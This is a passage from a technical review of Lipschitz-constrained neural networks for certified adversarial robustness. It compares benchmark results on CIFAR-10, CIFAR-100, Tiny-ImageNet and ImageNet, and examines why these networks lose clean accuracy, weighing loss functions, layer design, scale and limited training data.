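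A larger L can't repair such certificates, because the jumps don't shrink with the distance between inputs. Murray instead keeps the exact-arithmetic L and separately bounds the rounding error over all inputs within the radius. The margin must then exceed the usual requirement plus an allowance for rounding. His certifier computes the norms by Gram iteration and also accounts for rounding in that step. It rejected every certificate he had shown to be false and took milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. The stricter test lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where additional high-precision measurements before deployment recovered most of them.

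Murray's certifier covers only dense ReLU networks. The problem is more serious in low-precision formats. In a 16-bit format, he found false certificates with radii up to about 0.009. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which is even less precise, with a relative rounding error of up to 0.4% per operation. A certificate for a network that also makes its predictions in bfloat16 would have to account for these errors.

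## How much accuracy does a Lipschitz bound cost?

On CIFAR-10, the best 1-Lipschitz network of 2026 has an accuracy of 92.7% on unaltered test images, about 2 percentage points lower than an ordinary 18-layer network. On datasets with more classes, the loss is 13 to 20 points. The robustness certificates for 1-Lipschitz networks cover only very small changes to an image.

### Results on four datasets

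The table gives clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy, in percent, at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). The LipNeXt results come from Hu and colleagues. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet. These two papers also compile the older results. "Generated data" means that the training set included images generated by a diffusion model. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

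| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
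| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL X-Large | 236M | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL Large | 136M | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley Large | 21M | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
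| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL X-Large | 236M | no | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL Large | 136M | no | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
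| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL X-Large | 1.1B | no | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |

The two gaps in the ImageNet rows arise because Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt there only at radii of 36/255 and 1.

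In 2021, Cayley Large certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255. LipNeXt certifies 73.2% without generated data and 81.7% with it. But at 108/255, AOL Large still has the best result without generated data. It certifies 3.1 points more than the smaller LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is 9.9 points lower.

The value of 55.2% for the largest LipNeXt on CIFAR-100 may be a misprint. The model's accuracy drops by 8 points between a radius of zero and 36/255, then by 16 points between 36/255 and 72/255. The accuracy of the version with 256 million parameters, which used the same kind of generated data, drops by 11 and then 13 points.

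### The gap to ordinary networks

The 18-layer network that Wei and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.9% on CIFAR-100. Without generated data, LipNeXt scores 9.6 and 19.5 points lower. With it, the gaps shrink to 1.9 and 13.3 points, but these make LipNeXt look better than a like-for-like comparison would, because the ordinary network had no generated data and only about 11 million parameters.

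The original ResNet-50 in the PyTorch library, a standard 50-layer network, classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly, 19 percentage points more than the largest LipNeXt. Newer ordinary networks do even better.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the radius that the network has to certify. Hu and colleagues trained a second version of the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt for a radius of 1. Its clean accuracy fell from 57.0% to 41.0%, widening the gap to about 35 points, and it certified 22.4% of the images at that radius. An earlier network, LiResNet, certified 14.2% with a clean accuracy of 18.8%. Brau and colleagues describe how the loss function's temperature setting controls this trade-off. A higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

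The lost accuracy does come with greater robustness. Ten steps of PGD at an ℓ2 limit of 32/255 cut the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 51.7%. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 73.2% at the slightly larger radius of 36/255, even without generated data. The attack result is an upper bound on the ordinary network's robust accuracy, while the certified figure is a lower bound on LipNeXt's, so LipNeXt is certainly the more robust of the two at this radius if its certificates are sound.

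### What generated data and scale buy

A larger network trained without generated data can have lower certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues increased LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 3.5 points, but certified accuracy at radius 108/255 fell by 2.6 points. They report that certified accuracy keeps falling as the network grows further, and attribute this to robust overfitting on a small training set. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the same fourfold increase improved every figure in their table.

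Generated data removes the problem on CIFAR-10. It raised the 256-million-parameter network's clean accuracy by 3.2 points and its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 11.6 points. Doubling the network to 512 million parameters then raised clean accuracy by another 4.5 points and certified accuracy at all three radii by 0.6 to 2.5 points.

BRONet shows how much the gain varies between datasets:

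| Dataset | Generated images | Ratio to real training images | Gain in clean accuracy | Gain at 36/255 | Gain at 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 80 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 20 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet | 2 million | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The gains are smallest on ImageNet, but ImageNet also had the fewest generated images per real image. It is therefore unclear how much adding more generated images would help.

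Prach and Lampert (2024) found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that more training data reliably improved robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Brau and colleagues summarize the CIFAR-10 result as a gain of about 5 points in certified accuracy for each doubling of the training set. This rate can't continue indefinitely. Adding four million generated images makes the CIFAR-10 training set about 81 times larger, or more than six doublings. At that rate, BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 would have risen by about 32 points, to above 100%, but it rose by 7.7 points.

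The choice of Lipschitz layer makes little difference compared with data. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same basic architecture and trained each version with generated data. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, though memory limits forced them to use fewer layers for three of the seven. Size alone doesn't make up for a weaker design. On Tiny-ImageNet, the smaller LipNeXt reaches 32.0% certified accuracy at 36/255, while an SLL network with about 17 times as many parameters reaches 23.2%.

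Hu and colleagues studied scale more systematically on 400 of the ImageNet classes, at a radius of 1. Widening a 32-layer network from about 67 million to about 1.07 billion parameters raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameter count added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less. At a fixed width, certified accuracy was 26.9% with 64 layers and 26.8% with 128.

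On the full ImageNet dataset, doubling LipNeXt from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at 36/255. The larger version scores only 0.5 points higher than the 86-million-parameter BRONet with generated data. Hu and colleagues did not report an ImageNet result for LipNeXt with generated data, so these figures don't show what the two improvements would achieve together.

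### How small the certified changes are

On the 0-to-255 scale of an image file, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows an attacker to change a single colour value by 36 levels, or 1,296 values by one level each. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the change is 0.65 levels per value, less than the smallest step the file can store. A radius of 108/255 allows 1.95 levels per value when spread the same way.

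Everyday changes to an image can be much larger than the radii in the table. Few people would notice a CIFAR-10 image being brightened evenly by five levels, but this change has an ℓ2 size of 1.09, more than twice the largest radius. Turning a single black pixel white has an ℓ2 size of 1.73.

If an attacker spreads a change evenly across an image, the same radius allows less change per colour value when the image is larger. An ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so even a radius of 1 allows each value to change by only 0.66 levels, and a radius of 36/255 allows 0.09. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet therefore covers changes far too small for the eye to detect, unless the attacker concentrates them on a few pixels.

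### Comparison with adversarial training

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on Bunzel's 2026 list has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The largest LipNeXt has a similar clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. The 75.28% and 55.8% are not directly comparable, because the attack result is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the certified result is a lower bound.

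Each limit also allows attacks that the other excludes. A change within the ℓ∞ limit can have an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, about four times the ℓ2 radius of 108/255. But that radius allows one value to move by 108 levels, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

An ℓ2 certificate can be converted to an ℓ∞ certificate, with some loss of precision. An ℓ2 certificate at 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.95/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, so LipNeXt's robust accuracy at that ℓ∞ limit is at least 55.8%. Wei and colleagues measured 78.4% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 for a network they had trained adversarially at 8/255. The converted certificate probably understates LipNeXt's ℓ∞ robustness, because LipNeXt was trained to resist ℓ2 changes.

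The two approaches look closer when the attack uses ℓ2. In the same experiments, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of only 1/255 gave 93.7% clean accuracy and 86.4% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 limit of 32/255. The largest LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 81.7% at 36/255. Either network could be the more robust, since 86.4% is an upper estimate of robust accuracy and 81.7% is a lower one. However, the adversarially trained network used no generated data, and without such data LipNeXt's figures are 85.0% and 73.2%.

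Adversarial training also needs enormous amounts of data and computation to improve further. Brau and colleagues describe a network by Bartoldson and colleagues that reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law to such results and found that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

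### Comparison with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a closer competitor because it also certifies ℓ2 radii. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls smoothing and Lipschitz networks the two leading approaches for this norm.

Smoothing is ahead at large radii on ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents HyCAS, a smoothing-based method that certifies 32.7% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.5. Any certificate at 1.5 also holds at 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, so HyCAS leads by at least 10 points at radius 1. Its reported clean accuracy is 72.3%, against 41.0% for LipNeXt, although the clean and certified figures for HyCAS may come from different noise levels.

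The comparison on CIFAR-10 is less direct because the LipNeXt results stop at a radius of 0.42. HyCAS has a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a certified accuracy of 44.3% at a radius of 0.75. If LipNeXt's certified accuracy kept falling at the rate between its last two radii, it would be about 26% at 0.75. This extrapolation is rough, and training LipNeXt for a larger radius would probably raise that figure. LipNeXt's advantage is its clean accuracy, which is 7.3 points higher than HyCAS's.

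The smoothing results take far more computation. Hu and colleagues say that one certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) add in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that the memory required grows with the number of noisy copies. They also cite theoretical work indicating that smoothing can certify only considerably smaller radii when the input has many dimensions.

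Because smoothing takes so much computation, most tests of it use at most 1,000 images, according to Hu and colleagues. With 1,000 images, a certified accuracy of about 33% has a sampling error of roughly plus or minus 3 percentage points. Researchers usually keep the probability of a false certificate below 0.1%, and lowering it further requires more noisy copies of each image.

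## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a network less accurate on unaltered images. As Béthune, Boissin and colleagues pointed out in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), dividing an ordinary network's logits by its Lipschitz constant L makes the network 1-Lipschitz and leaves every prediction unchanged. But the rescaled network usually has tiny margins, so its certificates are nearly useless. Accuracy drops when the network is also trained to have large margins. Researchers have attributed this drop to the data, the layers, the loss function, and too few parameters or training images.

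Béthune and colleagues also proved that a 1-Lipschitz function can have large margins at inputs far from the decision boundary. For a classifier with two classes, one such function is the signed distance from the input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It changes by at most as much as the input does, so it is 1-Lipschitz, and it gives the same labels as the classifier. Its absolute value is exactly how far an attacker has to move the input to reach the boundary. For the two-pixel network, the signed distance is (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which is 0.141 at (0.6, 0.4), compared with the original network's certificate of 0.033 there.

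### Are the classes too close together?

If a cat photograph and a dog photograph were almost identical, no classifier could be both correct and robust on both. But Huster, Chiang and Chadha show in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that if any two examples with different labels are more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies every example correctly and keeps its label for any change smaller than c/2.

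Their proof constructs the function, which equals 1 at every positive example and falls linearly to 0 at a distance of c/2. It equals −1 at every negative example and rises linearly to 0 over the same distance. Everywhere else it is 0. The regions around positive and negative examples cannot overlap because the examples are more than c apart.

On CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at an ℓ2 distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. This separation would allow a certified radius of 2.29 for those images, more than five times the largest radius in the usual benchmarks (108/255).

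In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes, both within the training set and between test and training images. The last column of the table gives half the training-set distance, the largest radius the argument supports. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of the ImageNet classes.

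| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance, training set | Smallest distance, test to training | Possible radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The SVHN figures leave out three of 73,257 training examples, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also had a few duplicates and very noisy images. Apart from these exceptions, the classes are far enough apart that a classifier could be both accurate and robust to the usual attacks.

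Yang and colleagues then proved that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever the classes, and not just the samples, are at least 2r apart. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so after a change of size r it is at most r from its own class and at least r from the others. Dividing these distances by r gives scores that change at a rate of at most 1/r. The theorem states this bound only near the data, but it holds everywhere for each score because the distance to a class never changes by more than the input does.

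This classifier needs the distance to every possible cat picture, but a training set contains only some of them. With the training images alone, the rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification, and a new cat picture can easily be closer to a known dog picture than to any known cat picture. Huster and colleagues expected their own function to generalize poorly. Prach and Lampert estimated that solving this problem would take at least 10³¹ images, enough to bring the typical nearest neighbour to within a distance of about 1. They based this estimate on how nearest-neighbour distances shrink as CIFAR-10 samples grow, from which they inferred that the data behave as if they had about 28 dimensions.

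Separation therefore rules out one explanation for errors on the training set, but it doesn't settle whether the robust classifier can be learned from a realistic number of examples.

### What if the classes overlap?

Some images are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, at a rate called the Bayes error. An attacker can raise the error rate by pushing inputs into the ambiguous region. Suppose the input is one number, and the two classes follow bell curves centred at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best classifier uses the sign of the input and is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker can move each input by 0.5, the two curves are effectively centred at −0.5 and 0.5, and no classifier can exceed 84.1% accuracy.

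The attack lowers the best achievable robust accuracy here, but robustness doesn't require sacrificing clean accuracy, because the sign rule is best for both. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case where the two goals conflict. One strong feature agrees with the label most of the time, say 95%, and an attacker cannot flip it. There are also many features that are only weakly correlated with the label. If there are 10,000 of these, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1, their average identifies the class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 against the label reverses the mean of that average, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

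Yang and colleagues reply that such arguments depend on classes that overlap or nearly touch, whereas the benchmark classes are well separated. They also cite calculations in which the lowest possible robust error on the standard datasets was zero at typical perturbation sizes. Those calculations use finite samples too, so they cannot rule out overlap among images that nobody has collected.

Overlap is a poor explanation for the lost clean accuracy. An ordinary network misclassifies only 5.4% of CIFAR-10 test images, so ambiguity cannot explain most of the 15% that LipNeXt misclassifies when trained without generated data. For robust accuracy, Prach and Lampert cite human perception, which is usually both accurate and unaffected by tiny changes. This informal evidence suggests that a much better robust classifier of photographs exists.

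### Do the layers underfit?

Huster and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy to the networks themselves. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalized the product of its layer norms. A stronger penalty reduced clean accuracy and, past some point, no longer enlarged the certified region. The same happened on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. Adding layers helped only slightly.

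Their theoretical explanation concerns how often a function can change direction. Along any straight line through the input space, a network's total is the sum of the sizes of all its slope changes, plus the size of its slope at each end. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, so the total is 4. A linear unit with slope a has a total of 2|a|. ReLU cannot increase the total, and a weighted sum of units has at most the weighted sum of their totals. Under ℓ∞, a ReLU network's total is therefore at most twice the product of its layer norms.

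This is why |x| needs a product of 2, although its true constant is 1. More turns widen this gap. A zigzag with nine turns and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 20, so the product must be at least 10. If training holds the product at 1, the network can only represent a zigzag a tenth as steep, with margins a tenth as large.

Preserving the gradient with orthogonal layers does not make ReLU suitable. Béthune and colleagues cite a result by Anil and colleagues that a ReLU network which preserves the gradient's length everywhere can compute only affine functions. Sorting activations such as MaxMin remove this restriction, and Anil and colleagues proved that networks with these activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function if the layers obey certain norm limits. The proof does not cover the orthogonal layers that most people use, although Béthune and colleagues had not encountered a function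 that those layers failed to approximate.

Experiments with the newer layers contradict the underfitting diagnosis, at least on small datasets. Béthune and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. A 1-Lipschitz network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons reached 99.9% training accuracy. With a different loss function, it reached 99.8%, and its predictions were certified robust at a radius of 36/255 for 91% of the training images. Its test accuracy was 1%, as expected with random labels.

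Prach and Lampert did the same with the true CIFAR-10 labels. They trained a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 epochs without random crops, flips or other augmentation. It reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. The usual architectures therefore have enough capacity to fit 50,000 images, though a far larger dataset might still exceed it.

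Hu and colleagues nevertheless say that earlier Lipschitz networks often underfit even CIFAR-100. The random-label experiment used the same images, so the layers can represent a good fit, but whether training reaches one depends on the loss.

### How the loss function trades clean for certified accuracy

An ordinary network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its logits, which increases its Lipschitz constant. Béthune and colleagues proved that this constant must grow without limit if the training loss approaches zero. In their MNIST example, the largest spectral norm of any layer grew fivefold over 25 passes through the training data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

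A 1-Lipschitz constraint limits how confident a network can be, so easy images keep influencing its training almost as strongly as hard ones.

Multiplying the logits by a constant τ inside the loss restores the missing confidence. Béthune and colleagues call τ a temperature, but it is the inverse of the usual temperature, which divides the logits. In a small example, nine identical training images belong to class A and a tenth, at a distance of 1 from them, belongs to class B. The classifier computes a 1-Lipschitz score for each image. Positive scores mean A, negative scores mean B, and the absolute value is the certified radius. The table gives the scores that minimize the cross-entropy loss.

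| τ | Score on the nine A images | Score on the B image | Correct | Certified at radius 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.34 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | 0.82 | −0.18 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 8 | 0.64 | −0.36 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

When τ is below ln 17 (about 2.83), training produces a classifier that gets the B image wrong but has wider margins on the other nine. With a higher τ, a classifier from the same function class gets all ten right. But a 1-Lipschitz score cannot have a margin of 1 on both sides of a gap of 1, so correcting the mistake removes all the certificates at that radius.

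Béthune and colleagues found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. They trained a small convolutional network (1.6 million parameters) without data augmentation at six values of τ. The table gives clean accuracy, certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii, and accuracy under an ℓ2 PGD attack at the largest radius, all in percent.

| τ | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Under attack, 108/255 |
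| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

Reducing τ from 8 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 11.8 points and raises certified accuracy at 36/255 by 12.5 points. Certified accuracy is highest with τ = 2 at radius 36/255, τ = 1 at 72/255 and τ = 0.5 at 108/255. Reducing τ below 0.5 lowers accuracy in every column.

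At τ = 8, the network is certified robust on only 2.0% of the images at 108/255, but it withstands the attack on 38.8%. Some of the clean accuracy is therefore given up to make robustness easier to prove, without making the network correspondingly harder to fool. A stronger attack might narrow the gap between the two percentages.

A low τ also reproduces the symptoms that Huster and colleagues described. Training on all of CIFAR-10 instead of 10% of it raised clean accuracy by almost 14 points at τ = 8 but by only 2 points at τ = 0.25. The architecture was the same at both settings, so the smaller gain came from the loss, even though it looks like a sign of limited capacity. Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network by choosing the loss settings for accuracy.

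The value of τ at the end of training seems to matter more than its earlier values. On Fashion-MNIST, Béthune and colleagues started one network at τ = 1 and another at τ = 4, then moved both to τ = 2. The networks reached validation accuracies of 77.5% and 77.2%, and gave the same prediction for 93.5% of the validation images.

### Margin offsets and logit annealing

Other losses control more directly which images influence training. The hinge loss is zero once an image's margin exceeds a chosen value, so such images have no further effect. Prach and Lampert instead subtract a fixed offset from the correct class's score before applying softmax, so an image needs a margin equal to the offset to get the loss that a tie would give without it. By the margin certificate, the offset of √2 in their overfitting experiment corresponds to a radius of 1, and their usual offset of 0.25 to a radius of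 about 0.18.

They combine the usual offset with a temperature of 0.25, which multiplies the logits by 4. For two correctly classified images in a two-class problem, one with a margin of 0.7 and one with a margin of 0.1, the plain cross-entropy loss is 1.4 times as sensitive to the smaller margin as to the larger one. The offset and temperature raise this ratio to 4.6, so training concentrates on images that are close to losing their certificate.

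Lai and colleagues added logit annealing. Their loss also has an offset and a temperature, and it multiplies each image's cross-entropy by a power of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the power were 2, the easier image above would keep 2% of its loss and the harder one 42%. This slows the growth of margins that are already large, which they justify by reasoning that a Lipschitz network cannot enlarge every margin at once.

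Prach and Lampert provide the clearest evidence that the loss function matters. They trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture with two versions of a loss that divides the network's scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. With t = 0, shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't favor large margins. With t = 0.1, small scores stay small after the division, so training favors large margins again.

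| t | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 36/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

Networks with Lipschitz layers can therefore be nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. The 16 points of accuracy are lost when the loss rewards margins, and Prach and Lampert found no value of t that did well on both measures. Better losses can give a better compromise, but they do not explain why a compromise is necessary on test images when both goals can be met on the training images.

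### The law of robustness

Networks may lose accuracy because they are too small. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes far more parameters than merely fitting them. A model with p parameters that fits such labels on n training examples with d input dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant at least proportional to √(nd/p).

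The theorem makes three main assumptions. First, the labels contain some noise that the inputs don't determine. Second, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost the same value on almost all of them, as happens for random points on a high-dimensional sphere. Third, a small change in the parameters changes the model's output only a little. "Fitting" means that the average squared training error is at least ε below the noise level, so the model must have memorized some of the noise.

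The proof counts functions:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. Isoperimetry keeps its values close to their average, so it has little chance of matching the random part of the labels. That chance is at most about exp(−ε²nd/(10⁴cL²)), where c describes the input distribution.
2. A model with p parameters can represent many functions, but the number of meaningfully different ones grows only exponentially in p.
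3. For any of them to match the noise, this number has to make up for the tiny chance in the first step. So p, times a logarithm, must be at least proportional to ε²nd/L².
4. Solving for L gives a lower bound proportional to ε√(nd/p), up to that logarithm.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, each with d = 3,072 input values. About 50,000 parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but keeping L constant as the data grow would take on the order of nd, or 154 million parameters. Because only the ratio of margin to L matters, the law also limits the margins that a 1-Lipschitz network can have on noisy training data.

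*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) proves a version of the law for networks with limited weights. It assumes that the data are random points on a sphere, half labelled 1 and half −1. For a two-layer network with k neurons, L must be at least proportional to √(n/k), so keeping L constant requires about one neuron per example. Without the limit on L, about n/d neurons are enough. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 dimensions, that is about 16 neurons instead of 50,000. In deeper networks the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, so it no longer forces L to grow with n once the number of layers is proportional to log n. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) keeps the assumption of noisy labels but removes the other two assumptions.

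The law gives a reason to prefer large networks, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, because its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is so small that it excludes almost nothing. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) states the bound with explicit constants, including a division by 512. For a network with a million parameters on CIFAR-10, the bound is about 0.024ε, or less if the logarithm is included. It also applies to inputs scaled to a length of about 1. On that scale, a network that is 1-Lipschitz in ordinary pixel values can have a constant of up to 55.

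The law also concerns memorizing noise in the training set, which isn't necessary for good test accuracy. Networks with far fewer than 154 million parameters already fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly.

### What a limited dataset cannot teach

Prach and Lampert argue that the data are insufficient. They constructed a family of problems in which an accurate classifier is trivial to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, but no algorithm can find the robust one from the available examples.

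Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are 1 or −1 at random, and an unknown rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign is the label. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is 100% accurate, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny change. A robust classifier has to apply the rule to the first d − 1 coordinates, and since the rule can be any function, the labels of combinations missing from the training examples can't be inferred from those examples.

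With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 coordinates and so has about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and guessing on the rest gives a robust accuracy of at most 50.6%, averaged over all possible rules. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with d.

Real images follow more helpful rules than this, so Prach and Lampert looked for the same properties in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. A direction with little variation resembles the tiny coordinate, because a small perturbation can overwrite it. They trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on only selected components. The table gives test results in percent.

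| Components | Share of variance | Accuracy, ordinary network | Certified at 36/255, 1-Lipschitz network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 62 |

The components from 513 onwards contain 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy from them. The 1-Lipschitz network reaches 9% certified accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Networks can fit the training labels from the first 16 components but generalize poorly, as with the random coordinates in the theorem.

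The table supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it explains the whole gap. Removing everything after component 512 lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by only 3 points, so the network depends little on the faintest directions. With only the first 512 components, its accuracy is still 30 points higher than the other network's certified accuracy, so some of the useful but fragile information must lie among those components too.

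Other results also suggest that too little data contributes to the loss of accuracy. Prach and Lampert found that adding images helped much more than training longer on the same ones. After long training, fully connected and convolutional 1-Lipschitz networks performed almost equally well, so the built-in assumptions that help ordinary image networks learn from few examples seem to help little here. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training and two similar methods produced the smoothest and most robust networks, but these networks were much less accurate on test images than on training images, with and without attacks. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed the gap for two of the three methods.

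### Which causes have the best support?

On the full CIFAR-10 images, Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network, with augmentation, certified 93% of the training images and 62% of the test images at 36/255. Roughly, then, 7 of the 38 points missing from a perfect test score were already missing in training, and the other 31 were lost between training and test. Generalization from limited data is therefore the best-supported explanation for low certified accuracy on this dataset. The loss function is the best-supported immediate cause of lower clean accuracy, since changing it alone raised one architecture's accuracy from 76.8% to 93.2%.

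Restrictive layers were a problem for norm-limited ReLU networks, but sorting activations and orthogonal weights have largely fixed it. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's accuracy still rises as the network grows, which suggests that capacity still limits accuracy there. Overlapping classes are the least supported explanation for the loss of accuracy, although classes that are separated in a sample could still overlap among all possible images.

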